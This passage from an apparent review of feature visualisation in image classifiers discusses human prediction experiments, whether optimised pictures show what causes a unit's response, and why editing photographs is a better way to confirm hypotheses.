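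All of these experiments concern hidden units. The main evidence for output units is still the 2023 test of MACO, in which class pictures helped people with the covered-photograph task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same experiment, with the same number of participants and the same networks, so it is not a replication.

No one seems to have run a new prediction test on class outputs in 2025 or 2026. The pathologists' ratings of tissue pictures and Görgün and colleagues' study of VITAL's class pictures measured whether people recognise a class, which is a different skill from predicting a logit.

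The MACO test also had no group that saw photographs, so it cannot show whether class pictures help people more than photographs do. A group that saw only the class name would be just as useful, because a class picture adds something only if it helps people more than the name does, for example by revealing that the "llama" unit also responds to fences.

### Unnatural pictures as evidence of causes

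Defenders of feature visualisation can argue that the pictures reveal what drives a unit even if they look unnatural. In photographs, the features that cause a response appear alongside features that are only correlated with them. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates the two, because it adds only what raises the response.

An optimised picture can sometimes show what a unit responds to more accurately than photographs do. Suppose the logit for "cow" responds only to grass. The photographs that excite it most will probably show cows on grass, but an optimised picture may show grass alone. That picture would probably still score badly on the layer-by-layer check, because cow photographs also excite units for legs and horns. Geirhos and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check although the unit does not respond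 to the cow. A low score is therefore evidence that the network processes optimised pictures and photographs differently, but not that the picture is wrong about what excites the unit.

The task with the covered squares tested the causal argument more directly, and synthetic pictures gave people no advantage over photographs. This counts against the claim that people can identify causes from the pictures, at least for hidden units and with that method. The pictures may still contain the information, because the squares all had the same size and shape and so could not isolate small causes precisely, and people may not know how to interpret unfamiliar patterns. Borowski and colleagues make a related argument about their own task. They write that synthetic pictures are supposed to capture a unit's preferences more precisely because they are not restricted to natural images, but that this did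 not help people predict responses to natural images.

A more serious difficulty is that a feature that raises a unit's activation may play no part in how the network processes ordinary images. In the cat example, the optimised picture correctly shows that striping raises the logit, which matters if an attacker might add stripes to an image. But the photographs contain no striping, so striping cannot explain why the network recognises a photograph of a cat. The tenfold gap in activation suggests that pictures of real units may depend on similar effects, because part of the response must come from features, or amounts of them, that the photographs lack.

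A picture can still suggest what to test. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. Editing photographs could confirm a hypothesis about a class output. If the "cow" unit relies on grass, removing the grass from photographs of cows should lower its logit, and removing the cow should leave it almost unchanged. This test would not work for the striped cat picture because there would be nothing to remove.
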